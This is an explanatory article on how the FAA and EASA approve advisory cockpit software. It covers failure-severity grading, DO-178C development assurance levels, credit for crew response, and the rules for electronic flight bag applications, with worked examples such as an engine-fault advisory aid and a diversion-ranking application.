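# How the FAA and EASA approve cockpit software that advises pilots but does not fly the aircraft

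## What the FAA and EASA approve when they approve cockpit software

Airliner cockpits contain a good deal of advisory software, which gives the crew information, calculations, alerts or recommended actions but does not itself move the aircraft's controls. It may work out take-off speeds, draw maps, sound alarms or recommend manoeuvres. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both certifies aircraft and authorises airlines to operate them. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft for the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, while national authorities authorise most airlines to operate.

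Some advisory software is as simple as a tablet application that calculates take-off speeds from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. A traffic display in the instrument panel plots nearby aircraft so that pilots know where to look. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry in both the US and Europe, warns of nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend. An airline can put the take-off calculator on a consumer tablet, but the traffic display and TCAS must be approved as part of the aircraft's certification.

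### Approving the design

Airworthiness approval covers equipment as part of an aircraft's design. The main form of this approval is the type certificate, which the FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes as approval of the design of the aircraft and all its component parts. Early in a project, the FAA sets the certification basis, the rules that particular design must meet. The manufacturer then drafts a plan for each rule, stating which tests, analyses, inspections or simulations will show compliance, and carries out the plans under FAA scrutiny. EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes much the same sequence in four steps. For a large aeroplane, the process usually takes five to seven years, according to EASA's *From idea to the sky*.

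When a design has a feature that the existing rules do not cover, the agency writes special conditions for it. EASA did this for the Airbus A321XLR, which has a new kind of fuel tank inside the fuselage. CS-25, EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes, did not fully cover the tank, so EASA added conditions on crash safety, fire and occupant protection. Unusual software in an installed system can also require special conditions.

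A firm that wants to make a major change to someone else's certified design, such as adding a traffic display to an older fleet, needs a supplemental type certificate. According to the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, the certificate approves both the modification and how it affects the original design. Under the eCFR's *Subpart E—Supplemental Type Certificates*, a manufacturer altering its own product can amend the original certificate instead.

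The company that builds the display may also seek its own approval, called a technical standard order (TSO) authorisation. A TSO is a minimum performance standard for one type of article, and the authorisation allows the company to manufacture that article but not to install it in an aircraft. The FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* states that installation needs a separate approval, for which someone must show that the article meets the certification basis of the particular aircraft model.

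### Approving the airline's use

Operational approval is permission for an airline or other operator to use a tool or procedure in its flights. A US airline holds a certificate together with operations specifications, which set out the authorisations, limitations and certain procedures for each kind of operation it conducts. The eCFR's *Subpart A—General* prohibits anyone from operating an aircraft in violation of them. Some of the contents it lists for these specifications directly concern software, including the authorised method of controlling an aircraft's weight and balance, which many airlines now calculate by computer.

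The FAA still approves tablet software but requires less paperwork than it used to. An electronic flight bag is a device, often a tablet, running authorised applications that replace or extend the papers pilots carried. Type B applications are those whose failure would have a minor effect on safety. Operators used to have to list these in their operations specifications. Since the FAA's *Authorization for Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024), the agency has authorised them as part of the operator's overall flight bag programme, and the operator keeps the list.

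The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/1975* (2018) allows a commercial airline to use a Type B application only with approval from its competent authority. To get approval, the airline must provide evidence that it has assessed and managed the risks, checked the application's interface against human factors principles, and set up procedures and training, and that the hardware suits the application. EASA's *SPA.GEN.100 Competent authority* gives the decision to the Member State where the airline has its principal place of business, so an Irish airline normally applies in Dublin rather than to EASA in Cologne.

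Under the checklist in North Macedonia CAA's *Electronic flight bag* (2026), which follows the European criteria, inspectors confirm that a performance calculator never extrapolates beyond the published data for the aircraft. They also check that the system records every calculation and that the operator keeps the records for three months.

The authority approves an operator's use of the program. A company that flies its own business jet on non-commercial trips can therefore run the same Type B application as an airline without prior approval, although it must still carry out a risk assessment and establish procedures and training.

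The FAA and EASA decide separately whether to approve a design and whether to allow an operator to use it, but the two decisions are often linked. For certain en-route navigation authorisations, the FAA's *N 8900.758* makes the operator's permission depend on whether the approved flight manual documents the aircraft's compliance with the navigation standard. An airline seeking one of these authorisations cannot make up for a missing design approval with better procedures.

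### Which texts are binding

US aviation law includes statutes passed by Congress and, below them, regulations in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). The FAA also publishes a large body of guidance, including advisory circulars that describe acceptable ways of meeting a rule. The FAA states on its website that guidance lacks the force of law unless a statute, regulation or contract provides otherwise. The flight bag circular is typical in offering one acceptable means, but "not the only means", of getting authorisation. An operator that chooses this means should follow it in all important respects.

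EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)* describes three levels of EU regulation. The European Parliament and the Council adopt the Basic Regulation, and the Commission adopts implementing rules under it. Both are binding. At the third level, EASA adopts certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and guidance material, none of which is legislation. If an operator follows an AMC, however, authorities must presume that it complies with the rule. An operator that uses its own method must prove compliance and get approval before it starts. Calling AMC "non-binding" is therefore a little misleading in practice. The extra work of proving compliance falls mostly on applicants with unusual tools, because the published method is least likely to fit them.

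Certification specifications are non-binding when published, but they bind an individual applicant once they become part of an agreed certification basis. EASA's *FAQ n.19117* explains this for aerodromes, and the same applies to aircraft. CS-25 supplies most of the certification basis for a large aeroplane, and the manufacturer must then comply with it. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Air Operations* (2026) combines the operating rules, AMC and guidance in one volume, so readers have to check the label on each provision to see which kind of text it is.

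### The pilot's final authority

Whatever the agencies have approved, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and is the final authority on it, under eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the general operating rules as far as needed to handle it, and must send the FAA a written report if the agency asks for one. The airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also give the pilot in command full control and authority over the other crew members.

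The European counterpart, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012), gives the pilot in command final authority over the disposition of the aircraft. A companion provision, which Britain has kept as the UK CAA's *SERA.2010 Responsibilities*, makes that pilot responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not" and allows the pilot to depart from the rules only when absolutely necessary for safety.

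Both agencies consider the harm that software can do even when a pilot makes the final decision. The US rule on cockpit alerts requires designers to minimise false and nuisance alerts. The European guidance on classifying tablet applications, which survives in British form as the UK CAA's *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.141(b) Use of electronic flight bags (EFBs)*, counts design-related human errors as "malfunction or misuse" if they can reasonably be expected in service. If a confusing layout leads pilots to misread a number, the assessment of the application has to include that error, even though the pilot remains responsible for the flight.

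### Four meanings of "advisory"

The word "advisory" has largely unrelated meanings in this field. Pilots and engineers may call the traffic display advisory because it helps the crew stay aware of traffic but does not tell them what to do. The crew decides after looking at the display and out of the window.

In the design rules for large aeroplanes, an advisory is a grade of alert. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) has three grades, which depend on how urgently the crew must notice and respond:

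| Grade | Crew awareness | Crew response | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | Red |
| Caution | Immediate | Subsequent | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Required | May be needed subsequently | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions, but not advisories, must also attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The US Department of Transportation (2013) found that FAA documents generally use these three terms consistently, although some apply the broader word "alert" to indications of normal conditions.

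A TCAS resolution advisory is an instruction to make or avoid a vertical manoeuvre. Despite its name, it counts as a warning under the definitions above, not as an advisory alert, the least urgent kind, because it calls for an immediate response.

The "advisory" in "advisory circular" describes the document's legal force, not how urgent or optional the equipment is. For example, the FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010) is an advisory circular about the approval of alerting functions, including advisory alerts.

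### What decides how the agencies treat a tool

"Advisory" is not a single legal category, so the approvals an applicant needs depend on whether the tool is installed, whether a rule requires it, what its intended function is, and what happens if it misleads the crew.

Cockpit software needs airworthiness approval only if it runs on installed equipment. The FAA considers flight bag components installed when they are part of the aircraft's type design or of a proper alteration to it. Everything else is portable, so even a tablet that always stays in a cockpit mount can be a portable device. Airworthiness rules then apply only to its connections to the aircraft, such as the mount, the power supply and the data link. The take-off calculator on that tablet comes under operational approval. The traffic display and TCAS are installed equipment, so their designs must satisfy the aircraft's certification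 basis before any airline can use them.

Under the FAA's circular, a flight bag application may replace required paper but not installed equipment that the regulations require. The European Commission's definition of a Type B application is stricter, because the application may not duplicate a required system or function either. A tablet application that repeated TCAS instructions, even purely as a backup, would not meet that definition. In the US, an airline could argue that the application replaced nothing, but it would still have to persuade the FAA that a failure of the application could have no more than a minor effect.

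The agency assesses a tool against its intended function, which is the applicant's statement of what the tool is for. The same picture of surrounding traffic could help a pilot spot another aircraft or serve as the basis for keeping a set distance behind it, and the second use requires much better data. Some functions also bring specific duties. An EU airline that generates its mass and balance documents by computer must verify that the output respects the flight manual's limits, and must put instructions for using the system in its operations manual. Familiar functions get easier treatment, within limits. The UK CAA's *AMC3 CAT.GEN.MPA.141(b) Use of electronic flight bags (EFBs)*, another British text with a European origin, lists typical Type B applications, including browsers for manuals and flight plans, but covers them only if they have no novel features that create new forms of crew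 interaction or unusual procedures. A manual browser that worked in a very new way would therefore not automatically be classified as Type B.

Finally, both agencies consider the consequences of wrong output that looks right. They grade failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, from no safety effect to catastrophic, and a flight bag application's failures may be graded no higher than minor. In the US, the developer of a new kind of application must submit a hazard assessment, and the FAA must agree with the grade. TCAS would exceed the limit because a wrong instruction could steer one aircraft towards another. The traffic display is harder to grade without knowing how its maker intends crews to use it.

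The take-off calculator's grade depends on the pilots as well as the program. Under the European definition, a minor failure would not significantly reduce safety and involves crew actions "well within their capabilities". A wrong take-off speed meets that definition only if the crew can be expected to notice and correct it before the aircraft is too far down the runway.

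## How the severity of a failure sets the proof required

Any advisory tool installed in a large aeroplane must pass a safety assessment. The applicant works out how the tool could fail, grades each failure by how bad its effect would be, and produces more evidence for the worse ones. The requirement is section 25.1309 of the eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards* in the United States and CS 25.1309 in Europe.

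The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the US rule and added a separate "hazardous" grade, which EASA already used, so the two agencies now grade failures in the same terms. The FAA then issued new guidance in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B.

An airline cannot avoid the assessment just because a tool is optional. The FAA notes that failures of some required equipment, such as a transponder, may be only minor, while failures of an autoflight system that no rule requires may be catastrophic. Optional equipment is exempt from most of the assessment work only if its failure could not affect safety, as with passenger entertainment.

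Suppose a manufacturer equips a twin-engined airliner with a program that reads the engine sensors, identifies which engine has a fault and recommends what the crew should do. The pilots still move every lever and switch themselves.

### Stating what the tool is for

The assessment starts from the intended function. Under the guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, the applicant must state that function specifically enough for the agency to judge whether the design suits the task. A claim that a display will "enhance situation awareness" needs more explanation, because terrain displays and primary flight displays both do that, but in very different ways. The applicant should also describe the decisions and actions that pilots will base on the information, and what other sources they will consult.

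A statement that the engine aid "helps the crew manage engine faults" would therefore be too vague. A better statement would be that the aid identifies the affected engine and names the checklist to run, and that the crew confirm the diagnosis on the engine instruments before moving a thrust lever. Including the crew's check commits the manufacturer to proving later that crews can make it. If the manufacturer instead offered the aid only as a fault log for mechanics to read after landing, the assessment would no longer include most of the dangerous failures.

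### Listing what can go wrong

Engineers next carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they systematically examine what each function does and how it could fail. They do this early, often before anyone has written code, and update it as the design develops. The FAA's example is a predictive windshear system, which warns pilots of sudden wind changes ahead. Its software may be complex, but it has only a few kinds of potential failure: false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict windshear.

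For the engine aid, the list would include at least these failure conditions:

- The aid stops working and the screen tells the crew so.
- The aid stops working but the screen looks normal.
- The aid reports a fault when both engines are healthy.
- One engine has a fault and the aid blames the other.

The engineers must also consider combinations of failures, since several minor or major ones can together have a hazardous or catastrophic effect. Shared parts need particular attention. If the aid and the engine instruments use the same sensor, one bad sensor can corrupt both, and a pilot who checks the advice against the instruments won't detect the error because they will agree.

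### Grading each failure

The table below gives the grades and their probability limits, which are averages per flight hour for each failure condition. The last two columns show the matching development assurance level (DAL) and the number of objectives that software must meet under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software. The DAL sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the system.

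| Severity | Typical effect | Probability limit per flight hour | DAL | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 |
| Minor | Slightly more crew workload or slightly smaller safety margins | About 10⁻³, no calculation required | D | 26 |
| Major | Significantly more workload or smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ (once in 100,000 hours) | C | 62 |
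| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ (once in 10 million hours) | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ (once in a billion hours), and never from a single failure | A | 71 |

Installed equipment can have failures of any grade if the applicant supplies the matching proof, whereas tablet applications may go no higher than minor.

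The limits go back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They wanted a new design to do no worse, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ for all its systems together. To avoid having to add up every hazard on the aircraft, they assumed that it had about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them:

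10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

EASA describes the figure of one hundred as arbitrary. The FAA has kept the numbers because aircraft designed to them have proved acceptably safe in service, but it does not treat them as targets for the accident rate. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough to justify a design if experience shows that the supposedly "extremely improbable" failure does happen.

The grade also determines the kind of analysis required. For a minor failure, engineers can usually review the design and installation and show that the tool is independent of other functions. For a major one, they may be able to rely on the service record of a similar system, though a complex new system may need data on failure rates. Hazardous and catastrophic failures nearly always require a detailed analysis that combines calculation with engineering judgement. The engine aid would have no close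 predecessor, so its manufacturer could not rely much on similarity.

### Loss and misleading output

The assessment grades a tool that stops working separately from one that gives wrong answers, because the two failures affect the crew differently. If the engine aid goes blank, the pilots use the instruments and checklists they would have used without it. Their workload goes up a little, and the failure is probably minor.

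If the aid identifies the wrong engine as faulty, it could lead the crew to shut down the only good one. Pilots made this mistake without such software in 1989, when the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the working engine after a fan blade broke in the other. The damaged engine then failed on the approach, and 47 people died in the crash near Kegworth in England. An applicant would struggle to justify classifying the same error by the aid as less than hazardous, and the agency might well insist on catastrophic.

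EASA's guidance on fuel gauges separates the two kinds of failure, requiring the safety analysis to cover both a loss of fuel readings and readings that are too high. A pilot with a blank gauge knows there is a problem, but one whose gauge reads too high may fly on until an engine stops. For attitude displays, which show whether the aircraft is level, the guidance requires that dangerously incorrect indications without a warning be no more likely than "extremely remote", the limit for hazardous failures. In general, errors of more than 5° in pitch or 10° in roll count as dangerous.

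Misleading output usually sets the level of proof required for advisory software, because the crew can normally fly without the advice. The main exception is a tool whose silence means that all is well. If a warning system fails but still appears to work, its silence falsely reassures the crew, so in practice its loss is misleading too. The FAA tells applicants to treat the loss of a failure indication as a separate failure condition and to classify it as major unless they can show otherwise.

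Designers can use the difference by adding an independent monitor that compares the sensors and blanks the aid when they disagree, which turns some misleading failures into obvious losses. The aid will be unavailable more often, but that is worthwhile if a blank screen is a minor failure and a wrong diagnosis is a hazardous one.

### Why software gets a level and not a failure rate

A function's DAL is normally set by the most severe failure condition it can contribute to. If identifying the wrong engine as faulty is hazardous, the manufacturer starts from level B. EASA accepts that the architecture can change the levels of individual parts, for example where two teams independently develop items that check each other.

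Engineers can measure a pump's failure rate by counting how often pumps wear out and break. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in the code is there from the first flight and produces the same wrong output whenever the triggering inputs occur. How often they occur depends on where and how airlines fly. Nobody knows those inputs in advance, because a known mistake would already have been fixed.

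Testing cannot credibly measure failure rates as low as those required. The hazardous limit allows an average of one failure every ten million hours, and one computer would need more than 1,100 years to run that long. A team could run many copies at once, but the inputs would still have to match real flights, and changing the code would put the earlier results in doubt.

The agencies therefore look at how the developers worked. According to the FAA, engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one may have too many states to test or even to identify. For complex systems, applicants may use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. DO-178C warns against translating a software level back into a failure rate. Completing the demanding Level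 B process does not show that software fails less than once in ten million hours.

### What the software developers must show

RTCA, a US standards body, published DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the same text as ED-12C. The FAA and EASA both accept it as a way of meeting their rules. DO-178C sets objectives that developers must show they have met, such as that the source code complies with the detailed requirements.

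The number of objectives rises most between levels D and C, from 26 to 62, because from level C upwards the developers must also verify the detailed design and the code. Level A adds only two objectives to level B, but someone other than the author must verify the work for 30 objectives at level A, compared with 18 at level B, five at level C and two at level D.

Traceability links each system requirement to software requirements, then to the code that implements them and the tests that check them. A reviewer can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody has implemented, or backwards to find code that no requirement called for, which could do something nobody has assessed.

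In requirements-based testing, engineers write the tests from the requirements, not the code. If the engine aid must show a fault message when an engine's vibration is high and its oil pressure is low, the testers would try values on each side of both limits. They would also try abnormal inputs, such as a missing sensor or an impossible pressure, to see whether the program handles them correctly.

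Engineers then measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code those tests have exercised. Code that the tests never reached may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. How thorough the coverage must be depends on the level:

- At level C, the tests must execute every statement. For the fault message, one test with high vibration and low pressure would be enough to run the line that displays it.
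- At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false, so the testers need a case in which the message does not appear.
- At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three cases: high vibration with low pressure, high vibration with normal pressure, and normal vibration with low pressure.

This testing does not show that the rule is good engineering. If high vibration and low oil pressure are poor evidence of the fault, the aid can give bad advice while passing every test with full coverage. Checking that the requirements are complete and correct is a separate job, and probably the harder one for a diagnostic tool. The methods also depend on people having written both the requirements and the logic, so they fit machine learning badly.

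### What credit an assessment can take for the crew

The FAA allows applicants to count the crew's response when grading a failure, and applicants often argue that a wrong output is less serious because the pilots would notice it. However, the crew's response cannot substitute for sound design. The applicant must verify that the system provides the cue the crew are supposed to act on, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the right action in time. Pilots, engineers and human factors specialists review the case, and complex situations may need simulator or flight tests.

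If the crew can recognise the cue and the action does not overload them, the analysis assumes they perform it successfully. Otherwise, the applicant has to change the task or the system. The analysis gives no partial credit for crew action because both agencies state that calculating the probability of crew error is not currently feasible.

A companion rule, section 25.1302 in both the US and Europe, concerns the design features that lead pilots into error. Trained crews must be able to do their tasks safely with the equipment, which must give clear information and behave predictably. As far as practicable, it must also enable them to manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect in service. EASA accepts several ways of doing this:

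- The crew can detect the error or recover from it.
- The effects are evident to the crew, and the aircraft can continue safely.
- Guards, interlocks or confirmation steps discourage the error.
- The system's logic or redundancy prevents the error from having an effect.

The rule covers only errors made in good faith and excludes errors of skill in manual flying. A pilot who believes a convincing but wrong diagnosis is acting in good faith. The designer of the engine aid might therefore show the sensor readings behind each diagnosis and ask the crew to confirm which engine is affected. Training alone may not be enough. EASA says that past projects accepted designs known to contribute to crew error on the grounds that training or procedures would reduce the risk, and that this can often be the wrong approach.

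A failure's severity grade can depend on an assumption about how pilots will respond, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down automatically. Boeing graded an unintended activation in normal flight as only major, partly because it expected pilots to recognise and counter the movement. Two crews did not manage to do so, and both aircraft crashed. Congress then told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilot response times, and the FAA did so in its 2024 guidance.

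FlightGlobal reported that EASA had proposed a structured method for validating assumptions about crew behaviour, including how pilots recognise and diagnose a failure. EASA observed that most applicants did not validate these assumptions systematically. Its proposal calls for a documented process and traceable evidence, especially where the applicant has used an expected crew response to justify a lower severity grade.

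### A worked example with invented figures

Imagine that the engine aid gives plausible wrong advice once in 10,000 flight hours and that crews fail to notice in one case out of ten. Both figures are invented. The applicant multiplies them:

10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ uncaught errors per flight hour

| Calculation | Result per flight hour | Against the major limit (10⁻⁵) | Against the hazardous limit (10⁻⁷) |
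|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, caught or not | 10⁻⁴ | 10 times too frequent | 1,000 times too frequent |
| Wrong advice that the crew miss | 10⁻⁵ | At the limit | 100 times too frequent |

On paper, the aid just meets the limit for a major failure but clearly misses the limit for a hazardous one. It misses the limit for a catastrophic failure by even more, and in that case the manufacturer must also show that no single failure could cause the accident.

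The agency would not accept this calculation alone as proof that the aid meets the requirement for a major failure. The factor of 0.1 is a probability of crew error, which neither agency considers feasible to calculate. It would also be hard to know when the figure applied. Pilots who expect trouble in a simulator may check more carefully than pilots who have seen the aid give correct advice for two years. If a faulty sensor feeds both the aid and the instruments, the cross-check may not help.

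The applicant may also be counting the crew's vigilance twice. If the failure is graded as major rather than hazardous because pilots will usually catch it, their vigilance has already lowered the severity. Multiplying the probability by 0.1 then counts the same vigilance again.

If the applicant had established crew credit in the accepted way, it would have gained more than a factor of ten. If pilots could be relied on to recognise the wrong diagnosis and deal with it easily, the failure might only increase their workload slightly. It would then be classed as minor, and 10⁻⁴ would be well within the limit of about 10⁻³. But missing one wrong diagnosis in ten is evidence against that claim, and an authority would probably treat the trial as a reason to change the design.

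The figure of once in 10,000 hours has its own problems. If worn sensors cause the wrong advice, engineers can estimate the rate and reduce it. If software mistakes cause it, the agency will expect the developers to correct them and to show that they worked to the right level. An average per flight hour can also make a diagnostic tool look better than it is. If crews need the aid only once in 1,000 hours (also an invented figure) and it gives wrong advice once in 10,000 hours, it is wrong one in every ten times they use it.

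A manufacturer in this position could add the independent monitor, take the cross-check data from separate sensors, or limit the aid to displaying evidence without naming an engine. It would then have to redo the hazard assessment, because the new design might fail in new ways.

### Small aeroplanes and optional safety equipment

The full process is expensive, and the cost can keep useful equipment out of light aircraft. The US rule for small aeroplanes, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, uses the same severity grades and still requires worse failures to be rarer, but it omits the separate ban on a single failure causing a catastrophe. FAA guidance also relaxes the numerical limits for these aircraft. For the lightest single-engined class, the limit for a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, a thousand times the airliner limit, and level C software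 is acceptable. The standards body ASTM (2024) publishes a simplified safety assessment for small aircraft alongside a fuller one.

For light-sport aircraft, the rule in CustomsMobile's *Instruments and equipment* requires that equipment perform its intended function and that its likely failures not cause loss of control. The rule does not grade failures by severity.

The FAA has relaxed its approval requirements further for some optional devices. An angle-of-attack indicator shows how close the wing is to the angle at which it stalls, and it can warn a pilot who is about to lose control. Few light aircraft had one, partly because approval was expensive. In 2014 the FAA began to accept these indicators in small aeroplanes if the manufacturer declared that it had built them to an ASTM standard under a suitable quality system. The indicator could supplement the aircraft's existing instruments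 and stall warning but not replace them.

In 2016 the FAA extended the idea in its policy on non-required safety enhancing equipment, which covers general aviation aeroplanes and rotorcraft. Under the policy, a device can get a simpler approval if it adds to safety and its failure would have no more than a minor effect. The argument is that an imperfect indicator in thousands of cockpits may prevent more accidents than a fully certified one that few owners can afford.

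Misleading output is still the weak point of that argument. An angle-of-attack indicator that shows too much margin could encourage a pilot to fly too slowly. The FAA addresses this risk by keeping the required instruments and stall warning in place, so that the pilot never has to depend on the indicator. This works less well when pilots come to trust a device more than the equipment it supplements.

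## Apps on pilots' tablets: the electronic flight bag rules

Most tablet applications do not go through the safety assessment that installed equipment does, because neither the FAA nor EASA treats them as part of the aircraft's design. Instead, both agencies restrict what the applications may do and accept only those whose failure would have at most a minor effect. The FAA's restrictions are in advisory circular AC 120-76E of June 2024, which covers airlines, charter companies and some other operators of large or shared aircraft.

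Under the circular, an electronic flight bag (EFB) is any authorised device, or combination of devices, that is actively displaying Type A or Type B applications as part of an operator's EFB programme. An authorised tablet is therefore an EFB while it shows an approach chart, but it is an ordinary portable device while it shows personal email, and airline pilots may not use such a device for personal purposes at their stations while the aircraft is operating. The FAA wants crews to learn that an authorised tablet stops being an EFB once they open an application outside the two categories, so a pilot who installs a new program cannot rely on the tablet's authorisation to cover it.

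### Type A and Type B applications

The FAA lists 35 kinds of Type A applications, whose failure would have no safety effect. They include applications for fuel prices, pilots' duty-time logs, customs forms and the airline's policy manuals. A Type A application may not replace any paper or equipment that the rules require, and the operator needs no specific authorisation to use it.

Type B applications are those whose failure would have a minor effect. The 45 kinds include charts, flight manuals, weather information, electronic checklists, and calculations of weight and balance or take-off and landing performance. An airline may use them to replace required paper, such as charts, but not required installed equipment, such as a navigation display.

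Some entries have conditions. An electronic checklist on an EFB may not interact with other aircraft systems, so it can't sense a switch's position and tick off the item automatically. An oxygen calculator is for planning how long the supply will last, and pilots should use the aircraft's pressure gauge for immediate decisions.

The Type B list also includes audio transcription "intended for use only as a supplemental reference for voice communications". An application can display a controller's instruction as text, but the crew still have to work from the radio call. A transcript with one wrong digit in an altitude looks as convincing as a correct one. The circular sets detailed tests for performance calculators but none specific to transcription, so operators have to decide how accurate transcription needs to be.

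### Authorisation, and what changed in 2024

An operator applies for paragraph A061 of its operations specifications, which authorises an EFB programme as a whole. The programme includes the devices and applications, the procedures and training for using them, and the operator's system for managing changes.

*Aircraft Equipment and Operational Authorization*, by the app maker ForeFlight, reproduces the FAA's instructions to its inspectors as of December 2019. Inspectors had to observe a new EFB programme during at least six months of flights under a temporary authorisation. Throughout that period, crews had to carry an independent backup in case the EFB failed, but they did not use it alongside the EFB.

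The FAA's previous edition of the circular, AC 120-76D of 2017, had already abolished the old hardware classes and a third category of application, Type C. Besides leaving each operator to list its Type B applications in its own catalogue, the 2024 edition made some smaller changes:

- The FAA's list of Type B applications grew from 41 entries to 45. The new ones are audio transcription, basic traffic information, oxygen calculations, and voice or video calls to emergency medical services.
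- The text now covers crew members other than pilots.
- Operators should keep a record of each change to the catalogue for three months.
- Where an EFB application appears on an installed display, training alone is not enough to help crews distinguish it from certified information.
- Many instructions changed from "must" to "should", including the one to send the FAA a hazard assessment for a new kind of application.

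Leaving the catalogue to the operator reduces paperwork more than it relaxes control. The FAA still does not list adding a Type B application as a minor change.

### Following one new application

The FAA's lists include diversion policy guidance, weather and notices, but no entry clearly covers an application that recommends where a flight should divert if it has to. Such an application might rank airports using runway lengths, weather forecasts and notices of closures.

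The company would first send a functional hazard assessment to the FAA's Flight Technologies and Procedures Division. If the application fails to open, the crew can use the documents they would otherwise have used. The more serious failure is the application putting a closed or too-short runway at the top of the list. The company would probably argue that this failure is minor because crews must check the notices and the landing distance before they commit to an airport. That argument is stronger for a flight diverting because of fog than for one with a fire on board, whose crew may have only minutes to decide.

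If the FAA accepts the grade, an airline that wants the application evaluates it on the tablets its crews will use. The FAA expects the text to be readable in direct sunlight and at night, and the software to reject data in the wrong format. The airline should also consider what happens if nobody notices an error. Because crews would use this application in abnormal situations, the airline should test it in those situations in a simulator or an aircraft. If the tablets are new as well, it must show that they do not interfere with the aircraft's radios and navigation systems. For pressurised aircraft, it should also test a sample tablet in a rapid loss of cabin pressure.

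The procedures come next and should state when crews may use the ranking, which source takes priority if sources conflict, and how to report a fault. Training should cover the application's limitations and failures, and how to cross-check its inputs and outputs. Once the FAA has reviewed and authorised the addition, the airline enters the application and its version number in the catalogue.

The airline can make many later changes without FAA review:

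| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Add or update a Type A application | Operator |
| Update a Type B application or the operating system | Operator, unless the update significantly changes training, procedures or use |
| Any change that is more than minor | FAA review first |
| Add an application that is on neither list | FAA review, with referral to the Flight Technologies and Procedures Division |

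If the airline is unsure whether a change is minor, it should treat the change as significant unless its FAA inspector confirms otherwise. Fixing a fault in the airport search would be minor. Adding advice on when to divert would change how crews use the application, so the airline should submit that version to the FAA.

A new ranking formula is harder to classify because it could change the recommendations without changing the screens, training or procedures. Under the circular's wording, the airline could reasonably treat such an update as minor, but it would still have to test the new version before using it in flight.

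### Limits on calculations, weather and position

The FAA allows performance calculators on tablets provided they reproduce data it has already approved in the aircraft's flight manual. They may interpolate between published values but not extrapolate beyond them. Suppose a manual gives a take-off distance of 1,800 metres at 20°C and 1,900 metres at 30°C, with everything else the same. If the manual's method allows a straight line between the two, the application can give 1,850 metres at 25°C. If the manual's data stop at 50°C and the pilot enters 52°C, the application should give no answer. An engine may lose thrust faster above a certain temperature, so a trend that holds within the table may not continue beyond it.

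Developers also may not create a new algorithmic method to replace the manual's data. A company could not fit its own formula to thousands of recorded take-offs and use that instead, even if the formula were more accurate. Every result must be traceable to the approved data. Before crews use the application, testing must show that it stays within those data and correctly handles cases such as a climb after an engine failure. The same restrictions apply to weight and balance.

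Crews may use weather sent by data link for strategic planning, such as choosing a route that avoids a whole area of storms. They should not use it for tactical decisions, such as picking a path between two storm cells. The service is not reliable enough for that, and it updates so infrequently that a gap on the screen may already have closed. A graphical weather application must clearly show the age of its information, and it does not replace the aircraft's weather radar.

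An EFB may show the aircraft's own position, called "own-ship", only when an installed display shows it too. The aircraft needs a navigation display with a moving map for own-ship on a chart, a weather radar display for own-ship on a weather picture, and an installed traffic display for own-ship on a traffic picture. In flight, pilots manoeuvre by the certified displays and should be able to resolve any disagreement between those and the tablet. If the position signal fails, the application should remove the symbol within three seconds, because pilots could mistake a frozen symbol for a valid position.

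On the ground, where pilots can check the tablet against airport signs and markings, the FAA allows a total position error of up to 50 metres, about half the distance between taxiways at airports built for large airliners. A map with that much error can help a pilot who is lost, but it is not accurate enough to steer by.

### The European rules

EASA's *Transposition of provisions on electronic flight bags from ICAO Annex 6* (2016) proposed requiring commercial operators to get an operational approval for EFB applications, which authorities had no legal basis to issue at the time. Many commenters found it unclear which applications would need approval, so EASA moved the definitions of Type A and Type B into the binding rules. The two main provisions are CAT.GEN.MPA.141, which governs commercial operators' use of EFBs in general, and SPA.EFB.100, which requires approval for Type B applications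 but not Type A.

EASA's *AMC/GM to Part-CAT* (2019) gives lists of typical applications and a method for classifying the rest. The method starts by excluding three kinds of application, however reliable they may be:

- those that crews use tactically to follow a route or to avoid weather, obstacles or traffic in flight;
- those that crews may use to assess critical aircraft systems in place of installed instruments, or to manage such systems after a failure;
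- those that send data to air traffic services.

The engine aid in the earlier example could not be an EFB application in Europe, because crews would use it to manage a critical system after a failure. The diversion application would probably pass, because choosing an airport is usually longer-term planning. However, EASA defines tactical use as supporting short-term decisions but does not say how short, and a crew with a fire on board could be using the application's list of airports tactically.

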